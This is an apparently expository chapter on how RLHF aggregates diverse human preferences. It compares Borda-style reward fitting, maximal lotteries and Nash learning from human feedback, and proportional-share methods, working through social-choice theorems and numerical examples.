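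Such information makes it possible to learn the average reward. One method from Shirali and colleagues asks a member of every type about each pair of responses and keeps only the pairs on which they all agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that all types pick y rather than all picking z are the product of the types' separate odds. The logarithm of each type's odds is the gap between its rewards for y and z, so multiplying the odds adds the gaps, and these labels are enough to recover the sum of the types' rewards. Shirali and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, with three simulated types that preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.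 However, the method discards a lot of data. They prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly on comparisons, as DPO does, must ignore every pair on which the types disagree if it is to recover the right policy. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging them avoids discarding these pairs but takes more computation and storage.

### What Bradley–Terry fitting computes

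Standard practice is to fit one reward model to everybody's labels. To see which responses this favours, let P(y ≻ z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, and suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently, choosing y with probability D(y). If the model can give every response any score it likes, then with unlimited data the fit minimises

L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z D(y) · D(z) · P(y ≻ z) · ln σ(r(y) − r(z))

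where σ is the logistic function. Halpern and colleagues give the short proof of what happens next. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero yields

Σ_z D(z) · P(y ≻ z) = Σ_z D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is the Borda score of y, the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. The right side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict. With the fitted scores held fixed, Σ_z D(z) · σ(t − r(z)) increases with t, so a response with a higher Borda score also has a higher reward, and any response with the top Borda score gets the top reward.

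In the three-group profile, 65% of people prefer a to b and 40% prefer a to c, so with equal sampling a's Borda score is 0.525. Response b scores 0.55, because 35% prefer it to a and 75% prefer it to c. Response c scores 0.425, because 60% prefer it to a and 25% prefer it to b. So b wins, even though 65% of people prefer a to b. The fitted rewards, scaled to add up to zero, are about 0.07 for a, 0.13 for b and −0.20 for c. They imply that only 48% of people prefer a to b.

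With the values assumed earlier for this profile (1, 0.5 and 0 for first, second and third place), the average utilities equal the Borda scores because the values are evenly spaced, so b is the best response on average. If the 40% who rank b second valued it at 0.2, its average utility would fall to 0.43, below a's 0.525, but nobody's choices would change and the fit would still favour b. Similarly, if people always choose the response they value more, the fit in the two-group split favours A however much the minority has at stake. The loss in average utility, which social choice theorists call distortion, can be large in the worst case.

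Borda scores favour broadly acceptable responses. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of people choosing among summaries. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second has the reverse values, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, at 4/3, while the medium one averages 1. Yet the medium summary has the highest Borda score, because two of the three types prefer it in each comparison. Some people would welcome this as a sensible compromise, but an advocate of average utility can't, because the result doesn't reflect the first two types' strong preferences.

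A Borda score also depends on which alternatives the developer sampled. When sampling is unequal, a response drawn against itself counts as a tie. In the three-group profile, a overtakes b once c's share of the sampled responses falls from a third to below 30%. If the sample is 60% a, 10% b and 30% c, c wins. So any of the three responses can come first without anyone changing their preferences, and collecting more data from the same distribution won't remove this dependence.

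Shirali and colleagues checked how often this could matter using rewards they estimated from Pew Research Center surveys. A different sampling distribution could change the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top option for 136. In half of the affected cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. The data were survey answers grouped by political leaning, not judgements of AI responses, so these figures may not carry over. The risk may well be greater for language models because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, they tend to generate many near-copies of the same answer, and each copy counts as another alternative. One proposed correction gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, but it requires someone to choose a measure of similarity.

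### Majority labels and restricted reward models

Many developers collect several labels for a pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues observe that this changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland. Every P(y ≻ z) becomes 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score becomes the share of its pairwise contests that it wins, and ranking by the number of majority wins is the Copeland rule. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward model will then give a Condorcet winner the highest score whenever there is one, which ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting doesn't guarantee.

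Majority labels discard the size of each majority. In the two-group split, A now wins every recorded comparison, as it would if all 100 people preferred it. The best-fitting score gap is infinite, so in practice the length of training or some extra penalty determines how large the gap gets. In the three-group profile, each response wins one contest and loses one, so all three get equal scores and training leaves the reference model's probabilities unchanged.

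Xiao and colleagues think this helps to explain why RLHF works well despite its theoretical flaws. Datasets often contain only one label per pair, so the recorded preference is already 0 or 1. But the fit then finds the Condorcet winner of the recorded labels, which may not match the majority's preferences. If 60% of people prefer A, a single randomly chosen annotator has a 40% chance of contradicting the majority.

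So far each response has had its own freely chosen score, but real reward models must also score responses that nobody has labelled, which they do using features that responses share. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest such model, in which each response has a list of numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. They prove that fitting the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of convex losses, can rank one response above another even when *every* annotator prefers the second.

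Their construction uses three responses with features a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0), plus a near-copy of each. The copy of c can be c′ = (−0.01, 0.005). Suppose 60% of people rank the a pair above the b pair and the b pair above the c pair, and the other 40% rank the pairs in reverse. Everyone prefers c′ to c. Most of the loss comes from comparisons between pairs, where the features differ a lot, and minimising it gives the first feature a weight of about 0.27 and the second almost none. Since c′ has slightly less of the first feature, it gets a lower reward than c. Each group's ranking is consistent with some weighted sum of the features, but no single set of weights fits both groups. The fitted weights reverse the comparison that everyone agrees on because getting it wrong adds so little to the loss.

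Ge and colleagues show that majority labels don't solve this problem, since any linear rule based only on the majority winner of each comparison can also override a unanimous preference. They construct a rule that avoids the problem, a version of Copeland that considers only rankings that respect unanimity. They stress that their results are theoretical. In practice, developers often train the features along with the weights. Halpern and colleagues report that the failure extends to richer classes of reward model, but neither paper shows how often it happens in deployed systems.

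### Where the remaining randomness comes from

If the developer trained only for the highest average reward, the optimal policy would always give the top-scoring response. The KL penalty keeps the policy mixed. Under the formula given earlier for the optimal policy, training multiplies the reference model's odds of giving A rather than B by exp(β · Δ), where β is the tilt strength and Δ is the score gap r(A) − r(B). If both are finite, any response that the reference model sometimes gives will keep some probability, and any response it never gives will stay at zero.

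In the two-group split the gap is ln 1.5, so the multiplier is 1.5 to the power β. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives A.

| Tilt strength β | Reference gives A and B equally | Reference gives B 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 5 | 88% | 46% |
| 10 | 98% | 86% |

The annotators are the same in every cell. With β = 1 and a reference model that favours B, the majority's preferred response appears only one time in seven. The reference model's probabilities come from its earlier training, so they may have little to do with what these annotators want. In the three-group profile, with β = 10 and a reference model that favours no response, b appears about 65% of the time, a 33% and c 2%. These shares match neither the sizes of the groups nor the maximal lottery.

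A developer could choose a different penalty that makes the mixture match population shares, and real training may reduce variety for reasons outside this formula. But someone who accepts the averaging argument has no reason to want the mixture for its own sake. They would use the penalty to avoid relying too heavily on an imperfect reward model, so the more they trust the rewards, the closer they should be willing to get to a single response.

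## The case for maximal lotteries

Maximising average utility requires knowing how strongly people feel, which ordinary labels don't record. Fitting one reward model to the labels yields Borda scores instead, which depend on the alternatives the developer sampled. Supporters of maximal lotteries avoid both problems by using majority margins directly. They mainly argue that lotteries let a group escape Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, the best-known obstacle to combining people's rankings.

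### Arrow's theorem and consistent choice

Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, concerns rules that turn people's rankings of some options into one collective ranking. The Pareto condition requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that the collective ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. With three or more options, the only rules that always meet both conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences prevail whatever the others think.

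Borda scores fail IIA. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate this with five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, red second and green last, and the other two rank red first, green second and blue last. Across all the pairwise comparisons, red collects 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest Borda score. But if green is removed, blue beats red by three votes to two, although nobody's preference between the two has changed.

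One could instead score all three colours once and keep those scores when green drops out. Red would then win both times, but the choice between red and blue would depend on what people think of green. Brandl and Brandt, following Amartya Sen, argue that both versions of Borda are troubling. Keeping the old scores violates IIA, and recomputing them violates contraction, which requires that an option chosen from a set also be chosen from any subset that contains it.

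Economists have tried to avoid Arrow's result by weakening transitivity, for example by forbidding only cycles. The resulting rules usually give some people a milder form of dictatorial power. If cycles are allowed too, a finite list of options can have no best one. But if lotteries over those options are also available, Sonnenschein's theorem guarantees a best lottery whenever the collective preference is continuous and convex, even if it contains cycles.

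Convexity also keeps choices consistent. Besides contraction, Sen studied expansion, which requires that an option chosen from each of two sets also be chosen from their union. For lotteries, the union has to include all mixtures of its members. Brandl and Brandt prove that choices from convex sets of lotteries satisfy contraction and expansion exactly when the chosen lotteries are the best ones under some continuous preference that is convex in the two-sided sense, though not necessarily transitive.

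### Preferring the lottery that more often wins

To apply this idea one needs a description of preferences over lotteries that leaves room for cycles. Brandl and Brandt use skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, which Peter Fishburn introduced in 1982. It assigns a number φ(y, z) to each pair of responses, and for lotteries

φ(p, q) = Σ_y Σ_z p(y) · q(z) · φ(y, z)

The person prefers p to q if φ(p, q) is positive. "Skew-symmetric" means φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q), and "bilinear" means φ is linear in each lottery. Expected utility is the special case φ(y, z) = u(y) − u(z).

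A preference has an SSB representation if and only if it is continuous, convex in the two-sided sense and symmetric. Symmetry is a technical condition on any three lotteries p, q and r. Suppose q is as good as an even mixture of p and r, and the mixture λp + (1 − λ)r is as good as an even mixture of p and q. Then λr + (1 − λ)p must be as good as an even mixture of r and q. In the triangle picture, symmetry means that the lines of equally good lotteries are either parallel or all meet at a single point, which may lie outside the triangle. Fishburn was unsure whether to treat symmetry as a testable claim or as a convention.

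The pairwise-comparison extension is the simplest kind of SSB utility. It sets φ(y, z) to 1 if the person prefers y to z, −1 if they prefer z and 0 if they are indifferent. If one response is drawn independently from each of two lotteries, the person prefers the lottery that is more likely to yield the response they rank higher.

Suppose someone ranks a first, b second and c last. Under this extension, they prefer a lottery that gives a with probability two-thirds and c with probability one-third over getting b for certain, because the lottery gives a better result than b two times out of three. This holds whether c is slightly worse than b or a dangerous piece of medical advice. An expected-utility maximiser who values a, b and c at 1, 0.9 and 0 would instead choose b, because b is worth 0.9 and the lottery about 0.67. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people's choices fit the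 pairwise-comparison pattern.

Averaging these functions over a population gives the majority margins, so the pooled preference is the comparison by expected margin described earlier. Brandl and Brandt call this rule pairwise utilitarianism.

### What Brandl and Brandt prove

Their theorems concern rules that combine two or more people's preferences over lotteries into a collective preference. The individual and collective preferences must all be continuous, symmetric and convex in the two-sided sense. The other conditions are as follows.

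- **Pareto.** If nobody prefers q to p, the collective preference must rank p at least as high as q. If in addition someone strictly prefers p, so must the collective preference.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** For any subset of responses, the collective preference over lotteries on that subset depends only on people's preferences over those same lotteries.
- **Anonymity.** Swapping people's preferences among them changes nothing.
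- **Rich domain.** The domain is the set of individual preferences that the rule must be able to handle. It must include complete indifference. If it includes a preference, it must also include that preference's exact reverse and every version obtained by relabelling the responses. And for any preference over up to four responses, it must include one that agrees on those responses and ranks all of them above some further response.

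The first theorem applies when there are at least four responses. If an anonymous rule on a rich domain satisfies Pareto and IIA, every preference in that domain follows the pairwise-comparison extension.

The second theorem applies when there are at least five responses and the rich domain contains only pairwise-comparison preferences. Any rule that satisfies Pareto and IIA must then add up people's φ functions with fixed positive weights. Anonymity makes the weights equal, so pairwise utilitarianism is the only anonymous rule that meets the conditions.

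Intensities drop out because they only matter when a third response enters the comparison. A person's SSB preferences between lotteries over just two responses depend only on which of the two they like better. Brandl and Brandt illustrate the conflict with two people whose utilities run from 0 to 1. The first values responses x, y and z at 1, 0 and 0, and the second values them at 1/3, 1 and 0. Adding the utilities gives 4/3 for x and 1 for y, so x wins. If the first person valued y at 1/2 instead, y would win with 3/2. Neither person has changed their ranking of x and y, or any preference between lotteries over those two, so IIA forbids the reversal.

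An advocate of average utility can reply that the change is relevant. In the first case y is as bad as z for the first person, and in the second it is halfway between z and their favourite, which is a good reason to judge y more favourably. Much of the disagreement between the two views is over whether examples like this count against averaging or against IIA.

The theorems' minimum numbers of responses are easy to meet in practice, because they count every response that the rule must be able to handle, and a language model can produce far more than five. The three-group profile falls within the theorems if we treat a, b and c as a selection from that larger set. With only three responses in total, IIA restricts nothing beyond pairs, and some extensions that give extra weight to the gap between first and last place also work. With four, Brandl and Brandt construct a rule that satisfies Pareto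 and IIA but departs from pairwise utilitarianism for one specially arranged set of preferences.

The results depend more on other conditions. The first theorem fails if anonymity is replaced with the weaker requirement that there be no dictator. IIA applies only to sets that contain all the lotteries over some group of responses. If it applied to every convex set of lotteries, even pairwise utilitarianism would violate it, and no rule would satisfy all the conditions.

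Most importantly, the first theorem restricts how people can compare lotteries. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe maximal lotteries as the only probabilistic rule that satisfies Arrow's main requirements, under continuity, convexity, symmetry and "other technical assumptions". This description understates how restrictive one of the assumptions is. If a rich domain includes anyone who doesn't compare lotteries by which is more likely to give the better outcome, the theorem becomes another impossibility result, because *no* anonymous rule meets the conditions.

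### The contrast with expected utility

Suppose instead that everyone ranks lotteries by expected utility and the collective preference must do so too. Brandl and Brandt show that an anonymous rule can then satisfy Pareto and IIA only if all preferences are dichotomous, meaning each person sorts responses into at most two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. This result needs the same richness conditions except the last.

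The core of the proof uses two people, with everyone else indifferent. The first ranks a above b above c, and the second ranks c above a above b. They disagree about a and c, and about b and c. Brandl and Brandt show that the conditions force a collective tie whenever two people are opposed in this way, so a ties with c and c ties with b. Expected utility is transitive, so a must tie with b. But both people prefer a to b, so Pareto requires the group to prefer a too.

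Pairwise utilitarianism avoids the contradiction by allowing a to tie with c, and c to tie with b, even though a beats b. The best lotteries in this example are a, c and any mixture of the two.

Approval voting is the only anonymous rule that works when preferences are dichotomous, there are at least four responses and the domain has enough variety. It ranks each response by the number of people who find it acceptable and each lottery by its expected number of approvals. This score is linear, so some single response is always optimal. Dichotomous preferences may be realistic when annotators only check whether a response is safe, but such preferences can't describe the three-group profile, where everyone has a first, second and third choice.

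Giving up transitivity only for the group does not allow richer individual preferences either. With at least four responses, a rich domain includes someone who ranks four of them strictly, and the pairwise-comparison extension gives that person cyclic preferences over lotteries. If individuals must have transitive preferences over lotteries, an impossibility result therefore applies again.

### Solving for a maximal lottery

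A maximal lottery is a best choice under pairwise utilitarianism. It is also the solution to a game. Two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice, and the second pays the first the majority margin of the first player's response over the second's. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. A maximal lottery is a way of randomising that makes a player's worst expected result as good as possible, and it solves this linear program:

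maximise v
subject to Σ_y p(y) · m(y, z) ≥ v for every response z,
Σ_y p(y) = 1, and p(y) ≥ 0 for every y

We need to check only single responses z, because the expected margin against a lottery is an average of the margins against the responses in it. The game is symmetric, so neither player can guarantee more than zero, and the best v is always 0. The mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed the solution in 1965, and Fishburn developed it in 1984. Halpern and colleagues note that others later rediscovered it under names such as the "von Neumann winner".

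In the three-group profile, a beats b by 30 percentage points, b beats c by 50, and c beats a by 20. Writing p_a, p_b and p_c for the three probabilities, the constraints with v = 0 are:

- against a: 20p_c − 30p_b ≥ 0, so p_c ≥ 1.5p_b
- against b: 30p_a − 50p_c ≥ 0, so p_a ≥ (5/3)p_c
- against c: 50p_b − 20p_a ≥ 0, so p_b ≥ 0.4p_a

Together, the three constraints require p_c to be at least 1.5 × 0.4 × 5/3 times itself. That product is exactly 1, so all three constraints must hold with equality. This puts the probabilities of a, b and c in the ratio 5 to 2 to 3, so the only maximal lottery is the unbeaten one described earlier, with 50% a, 20% b and 30% c.

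Each response gets a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Oddly, b gets the lowest probability even though it is the Borda winner. Its Borda score is high mainly because it beats c by a large margin. In the game, c beats a, which the lottery picks often, but b beats c by so much that a small probability of b is enough to offset this weakness.

The probabilities don't match the sizes of the groups either. The 35% who like b best get it 20% of the time, while the 25% who like c best get it 30% of the time. The probabilities can also change abruptly. As c's lead over a shrinks towards zero, the lottery approaches 62.5% a and 37.5% c. If a gains any lead over c, it becomes the Condorcet winner and gets 100%.

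### When one response takes everything

Maximal lotteries give a Condorcet winner all the probability, so A would still be chosen with certainty in the two-group split if the minority were 49% instead of 40%. The rule randomises to deal with cycles and does not protect a minority that a consistent majority outvotes.

A maximal lottery can also pass over good compromises. Suppose the two-group example included a blended reply that everyone values at 0.95, with their preferred reply worth 1 and the other worth 0. The 60% group would still slightly prefer A to the blend, so A would remain the Condorcet winner and the minority would still get nothing, even though the blend's average utility is 0.95 and A's is 0.6. An averaged reward would favour the blend, but only if the developer could find out these utilities. Halpern and colleagues report that, when a developer has only anonymous pairwise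 labels, maximal lotteries have a better worst-case guarantee on average utility than Borda-style fitting.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard following the majority as a virtue. In their colour example, where three out of five people put blue first, they think a model should answer blue. They also consider the objection that a single response is unlikely to beat every other text a model could write. They answer it with the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. There might be no single best summary of the French Revolution, but there could be a set of good summaries that majorities prefer to everything else.

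Maximal lotteries only choose responses from the Smith set. If a lottery sometimes chose a response from outside the set, we could move that probability to the set's members, in proportion to the probabilities they already had. The new lottery would tie with the old one when the old one chose a member and beat it otherwise, so the old one could not be maximal. This excludes responses that lose to every member of the Smith set, but it does not limit the size of the set.

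### Copies, withdrawn options and merged populations

Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the other responses' probabilities in a maximal lottery. If someone adds a copy of a to the three-group profile, a and its copy share 50%, and b and c keep their 20% and 30%. Adding a copy can change the ranking by Borda score, however. With equal sampling and one extra copy of a, a overtakes b by 0.5125 to 0.4875.

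Near-copies are harder to handle, and Halpern and colleagues warn that they can affect the lottery however close they are to the original. Suppose a rewording of a has the same margins as a against b and c, but slightly more people prefer the rewording to a than the reverse. The rewording then takes all of a's 50%. This change is harmless because users see nearly the same text, but it shows that the probability of any particular string can be unstable.

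If a maximal lottery never gives a certain response, the lottery is still maximal when that response is withdrawn, as contraction requires. In the budget example from Brandl and Brandt, four parties' proposals include a majority cycle, and the best mixture gives a weight of 1/6 each to A and B, 2/3 to C and nothing to D. D would beat B in a direct vote, but it loses to the mixture. The mixture is still best if D's supporters withdraw D.

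Maximal lotteries are also population-consistent. If the same lottery is maximal for two separate populations, it is maximal for the two combined. The combined margins are averages of the separate margins, weighted by population size, so if the lottery's expected margin against every response is at least zero in both populations, it is at least zero in the combined population. A developer who collects labels in two countries and finds the same maximal lottery in each can pool the data, and that lottery will still be maximal. In an earlier paper, Brandl, Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig derive maximal lotteries from consistency conditions of this sort, without relying on Arrow's conditions.

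### The link to Nash learning from human feedback

For one prompt and without a KL penalty, the solution of the NLHF game is a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this by relating the NLHF payoff, which is the chance of being preferred, to the majority margin. If people who are indifferent between y and z count as half for each, then

P(y preferred to z) + ½ · P(indifferent) = ½ + ½ · m(y, z)

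Averaging over the responses of two policies π and π′ gives an expected payoff of ½ + ½ · M(π, π′). Halving the margin and adding a constant doesn't change which policy has the best worst-case payoff, so both games have the same solutions.

Real annotators usually have to pick a response even when they have no preference. The result still holds if they then choose at random, but it can fail if they tend to pick whichever response appears first, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend randomising the order. The developer also needs to know the preference probabilities for every pair of responses the model might give, which in practice means estimating them with another model.

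A KL penalty changes the solution. The usual version subtracts from each player's payoff τ times the divergence of that player's policy from the reference model. In the two-group split, 60% of people prefer A, so moving all of a policy's probability from B to A raises its payoff before the penalty by 0.1, whatever the opponent does. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the equilibrium odds of giving A are exp(0.1/τ) to 1. With τ = 0.1 the policy gives A 73% of the time, and with τ = 0.02 more than 99%. Without the penalty it would always give A, so B's share comes entirely from the penalty.

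### Are cycles a reason to reject the rule?

Many people would be uneasy basing decisions on cyclic preferences. The standard worry is the money pump. In the three-group profile, a group that now gets a would pay a little to switch to c, a little more to switch to b, and more again to return to a.

Brandl and Brandt quote Fishburn's reply that this argument applies transitive thinking about money to intransitive preferences. Their own, more useful reply is that the money pump works by offering a few options at a time. If the group could choose from all the lotteries over a, b and c at once, it would pick the maximal lottery and have no reason to pay for a swap, since it prefers no other lottery to that one. They consider transitivity convenient but not necessary for rational choice, because contraction and expansion hold without it.

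This seems a good answer when a developer can choose from every lottery, but it is weaker when choices come one at a time. A developer who replaces a model whenever a majority prefers the new version could move from a to c to b and back to a. Convexity also doesn't guarantee a best choice among three finished models whose win rates form a cycle, unless the developer is willing to assign users to them at random.

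Losing intensities is a more serious problem. Suppose the three-group profile also includes a fourth response, d, a bland reply that each group ranks just above its least favourite. The majority margins among a, b and c stay the same, and d loses to each of these three responses, so the maximal lottery still picks a, b and c with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30% and never picks d. Now suppose everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.9, d at 0.85 and their last choice at 0.

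| Group | Ranking, best first | Expected utility of the maximal lottery | Utility of always giving d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | a, b, d, c | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 35% | b, c, d, a | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| 25% | c, a, d, b | 0.75 | 0.85 |

If people rank policies by expected utility, they would all prefer d for certain to the lottery. Under the pairwise-comparison extension, none of them would, because the lottery gives the first group something better than d 70% of the time and the third group 80%, while the second group, at exactly 50%, is indifferent. So the lottery violates the Pareto condition under expected utility but satisfies it under the pairwise-comparison extension, and we can't tell from pairwise labels alone which account of how people value lotteries is right.

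## The case for giving each group a share of the output

If both groups in the two-group split have equal stakes, averaging utilities and choosing a maximal lottery both give A every time, no matter how narrow the majority. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that when opinion is almost evenly divided, these methods can leave nearly half the population unrepresented, and a tiny change in opinion can reverse the whole policy.

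Two related views would give B some of the probability. The first is that each response's probability should match the share of people who favour it. The second is that the developer should maximise a concave function of the groups' utilities, so that a gain for a group that is doing badly counts for more than an equal gain for a group that is doing well. Both views can lead to a 60–40 lottery in the two-group split, but they lead to different lotteries when there are three responses.

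### Drawing a person at random

The simplest way to give people proportional shares is to pick one person at random and give the response that person likes best. Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship. Each response's probability equals the share of people who rank it first, so A has a probability of 60% in the two-group split, and a, b and c have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% in the three-group profile.

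Random dictatorship is strategyproof, meaning nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. A person's report matters only if the draw picks them, and then they get whatever they named, so they can't do better than to name their true favourite.

Under both Borda scoring and maximal lotteries, groups can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. In the three-group profile, b has the highest Borda score, 0.55. If a quarter of the 40% group falsely ranked b last, b's score would fall to 0.50 and the group's favourite, a, would win with 0.525. Under maximal lotteries, if the 35% who prefer b falsely ranked c first, c would beat both a and b by 60 to 40 and get all the probability. With the values assumed earlier, this would raise the 35% group's expected utility from 0.35 to 0.5.

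However, strategyproofness supports proportional shares most strongly when three or more responses compete. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that Allan Gibbard's 1977 result, which singles out random dictatorship, applies when people may have any preferences over the outcomes. In their setting of many two-option queries with linear utilities, the developer can also hold a separate vote on each query. This is strategyproof as long as an extra vote for an option never lowers its probability, and simple majority voting meets that condition. So a majority vote that always gives A in the two-group split is just as resistant to lying as proportional shares.

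Drawing a new person for each query gives everyone the same expected welfare as drawing one person for the whole deployment, so one person's views need not govern every answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model with fixed parameters can achieve this expected welfare by randomising, either exactly or in the limit.

In the worst case, random dictatorship provably achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total utility. The proof constructs a case in which people have strong interests that conflict and cancel out in the total, and one weak interest that they all share. Each person's favourite model pursues their strong interest and does almost nothing for the shared one, so choosing a favourite at random adds almost nothing to the total. In data on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI responses, however, random dictatorship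 lost only a limited fraction of the best total, and it lost less where majorities were larger.

### Matching the annotators' choice probabilities

A developer can also choose a training objective that aims to give each group a share of the output. In an early version of this idea, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) assumed a single annotator with an implicit distribution p* over responses, who picks y over z with probability p*(y) / (p*(y) + p*(z)). This is the Bradley–Terry model with r(y) = ln p*(y). Fitting a reward model therefore recovers p*, up to a constant factor, and the developer could use p* itself as the policy. They ran a simulation in which each response was a number between −10 and 10, and a small neural network trained on 32,768 comparisons recovered a distribution with two peaks. They warned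 that the approach could have problems when annotators have diverse viewpoints.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, designed a training objective that reproduces the reward model's preference probabilities:

maximise Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − Σ_y π(y) · ln π(y)

The second term, including its minus sign, is the policy's entropy, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the objective, so r(y) − ln π(y) must be the same for every response. This gives π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)). In the two-group split the reward gap is ln 1.5, so the odds of A are 1.5 to 1, or 60–40.

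This also explains why the usual KL penalty gave 60–40 earlier with an even reference model and a tilt strength of 1. With an even reference, the penalty is a constant minus the entropy, so at this tilt strength the two objectives differ only by a constant. Other settings usually produce a mismatch, which Xiao and colleagues call an algorithmic bias because it would remain even if the reward model represented people's preferences perfectly. In its extreme form, which they call preference collapse, minority responses all but disappear. Stopping training early doesn't fully solve the problem, because the training target is still wrong.

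Xiao and colleagues apply their objective only to responses that resemble natural language. Nonsensical strings are so numerous that, unless their rewards were extremely low, they would together receive most of the probability in a distribution proportional to exp(r(y)). They used KL divergence to measure how far trained models were from the reward model's distribution. Compared with standard RLHF, their method reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, both open language models. Because the target came from a reward model, these figures don't measure how well the outputs matched what people actually wanted.

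The connection to random dictatorship is close when each query has two options. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that chooses between them with the probabilities that a pooled Bradley–Terry fit predicts. If the training and deployment queries have the same distribution, each person's expected welfare is the same under this model as it would be if a randomly chosen annotator picked the answer to each query. Annotators who label more queries are more likely to be drawn, so whoever recruits the annotators also sets each group's share of the output.

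With three responses the two can differ. With the rewards fitted earlier to the three-group profile, preference matching gives response a 35% of the time, b 38% and c 27%. Response b is the most likely, although more people rank a first. Under Dumoulin and colleagues' assumption, the odds of preferring a to b, b to c and c to a must multiply to 1. Here they multiply to about 8.4, so no distribution over the responses could reproduce these people's pairwise choices in the way the assumption requires.

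### Why pairwise data do not fix group shares

Pairwise win rates may not show how many people rank each response first. Kim and colleagues give an example with responses x, y and z. In the first population, one third of people rank them x, y, z, another third y, x, z, and the rest z, x, y. In the second, two thirds rank them x, y, z and one third z, y, x. In both, two thirds of people prefer x to y, two thirds prefer x to z, and two thirds prefer y to z. But random dictatorship would give each response a third of the probability in the first population, and would give x two thirds, z one third and y nothing in the second.

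A method that uses only the win rates can't distinguish these populations, so it can't implement random dictatorship in general. A developer could avoid this problem by asking each annotator to pick a favourite from the full list of responses, but that isn't practical when a model can write an enormous number of them.

Kim and colleagues instead guarantee each response a fraction of its share. Anyone who ranks y first prefers it to every alternative, so the share of such people can't exceed y's lowest win rate. Their algorithm uses this upper bound:

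u(y) = min_z P(y ≻ z), and π(y) = u(y) / Σ_z u(z)

Each response's probability is then at least 1/Σ_z u(z) times the share of people who rank it first. In the example above, the bounds are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which sum to 4/3. The policy gives x probability 1/2 and y and z 1/4 each, so in either population every response's probability is at least 3/4 of the share of people who rank it first.

In the three-group profile, the lowest win rates are 0.40 for a, 0.35 for b and 0.25 for c, which add up to 1. A response's first-choice share can't exceed its lowest win rate, and the shares must also add up to 1, so each share must equal that rate. The pairwise data therefore determine the shares in this case, and the algorithm gives the same lottery as random dictatorship. It also gives 60–40 in the two-group split.

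### What the proportionality axioms require

Kim and colleagues justify the algorithm with four axioms, two of which are familiar from voting theory. Monotonicity requires that moving a response up in someone's ranking must not lower its probability. Under their version of Pareto efficiency, if everyone prefers one response to another, the first must be at least as likely as the second.

The other two axioms are new. Population-proportional alignment requires every response that someone ranks first to get a probability of at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. Population-bounded manipulability limits how far a group can raise the probability of its favourite by lying, so that only a group that makes up the whole population can get its favourite every time. The algorithm meets this condition with a limit halfway between the group's share and 1, which is 70%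 for a group of 40%. In the three-group profile, the more exact bound equals the group's share, so lying can't raise the probability of any group's favourite. But the axiom covers only first choices, and some groups might lie to get their second choice more often.

Any rule that guarantees such shares must sometimes give a Condorcet winner a probability below 1, as the two-group split shows. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter that moves the policy towards the response with the highest u. A Condorcet winner, if one exists, has the highest u, so a large enough value of the parameter gives it nearly all the probability.

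Their first experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Maximising a fitted reward and solving the NLHF game both beat a random choice of film about 77–78% of the time, but gave no probability to some films that people had ranked first. The proportional algorithm beat a random choice only 60% of the time, but on average the film that got the smallest fraction of its share still got about 49% of it.

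The evidence from language models is more limited. In a test with 1,000 simulated people choosing among ten colours, the worst-treated colour got about 9% of its share under the proportional method and almost nothing under DPO. Kim and colleagues also simulated groups of 80% and 20% on prompts from a public instruction dataset. When the groups differed over the expertise they wanted, the worst-treated group got 14% of its share under the proportional method and 13% under DPO. When they differed over style, it got 50% under the proportional method and 38% under DPO. Kim and colleagues describe these results as initial evidence because such shares are hard to measure in free text.

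Two problems get worse as the number of responses grows. First, when there are M responses, no method based on pairwise data can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share. If every comparison is an even split, half of the population may rank one response first and the other half may rank it last, but no one can tell from the data which response it is. With 100 responses, the limit is 2%.

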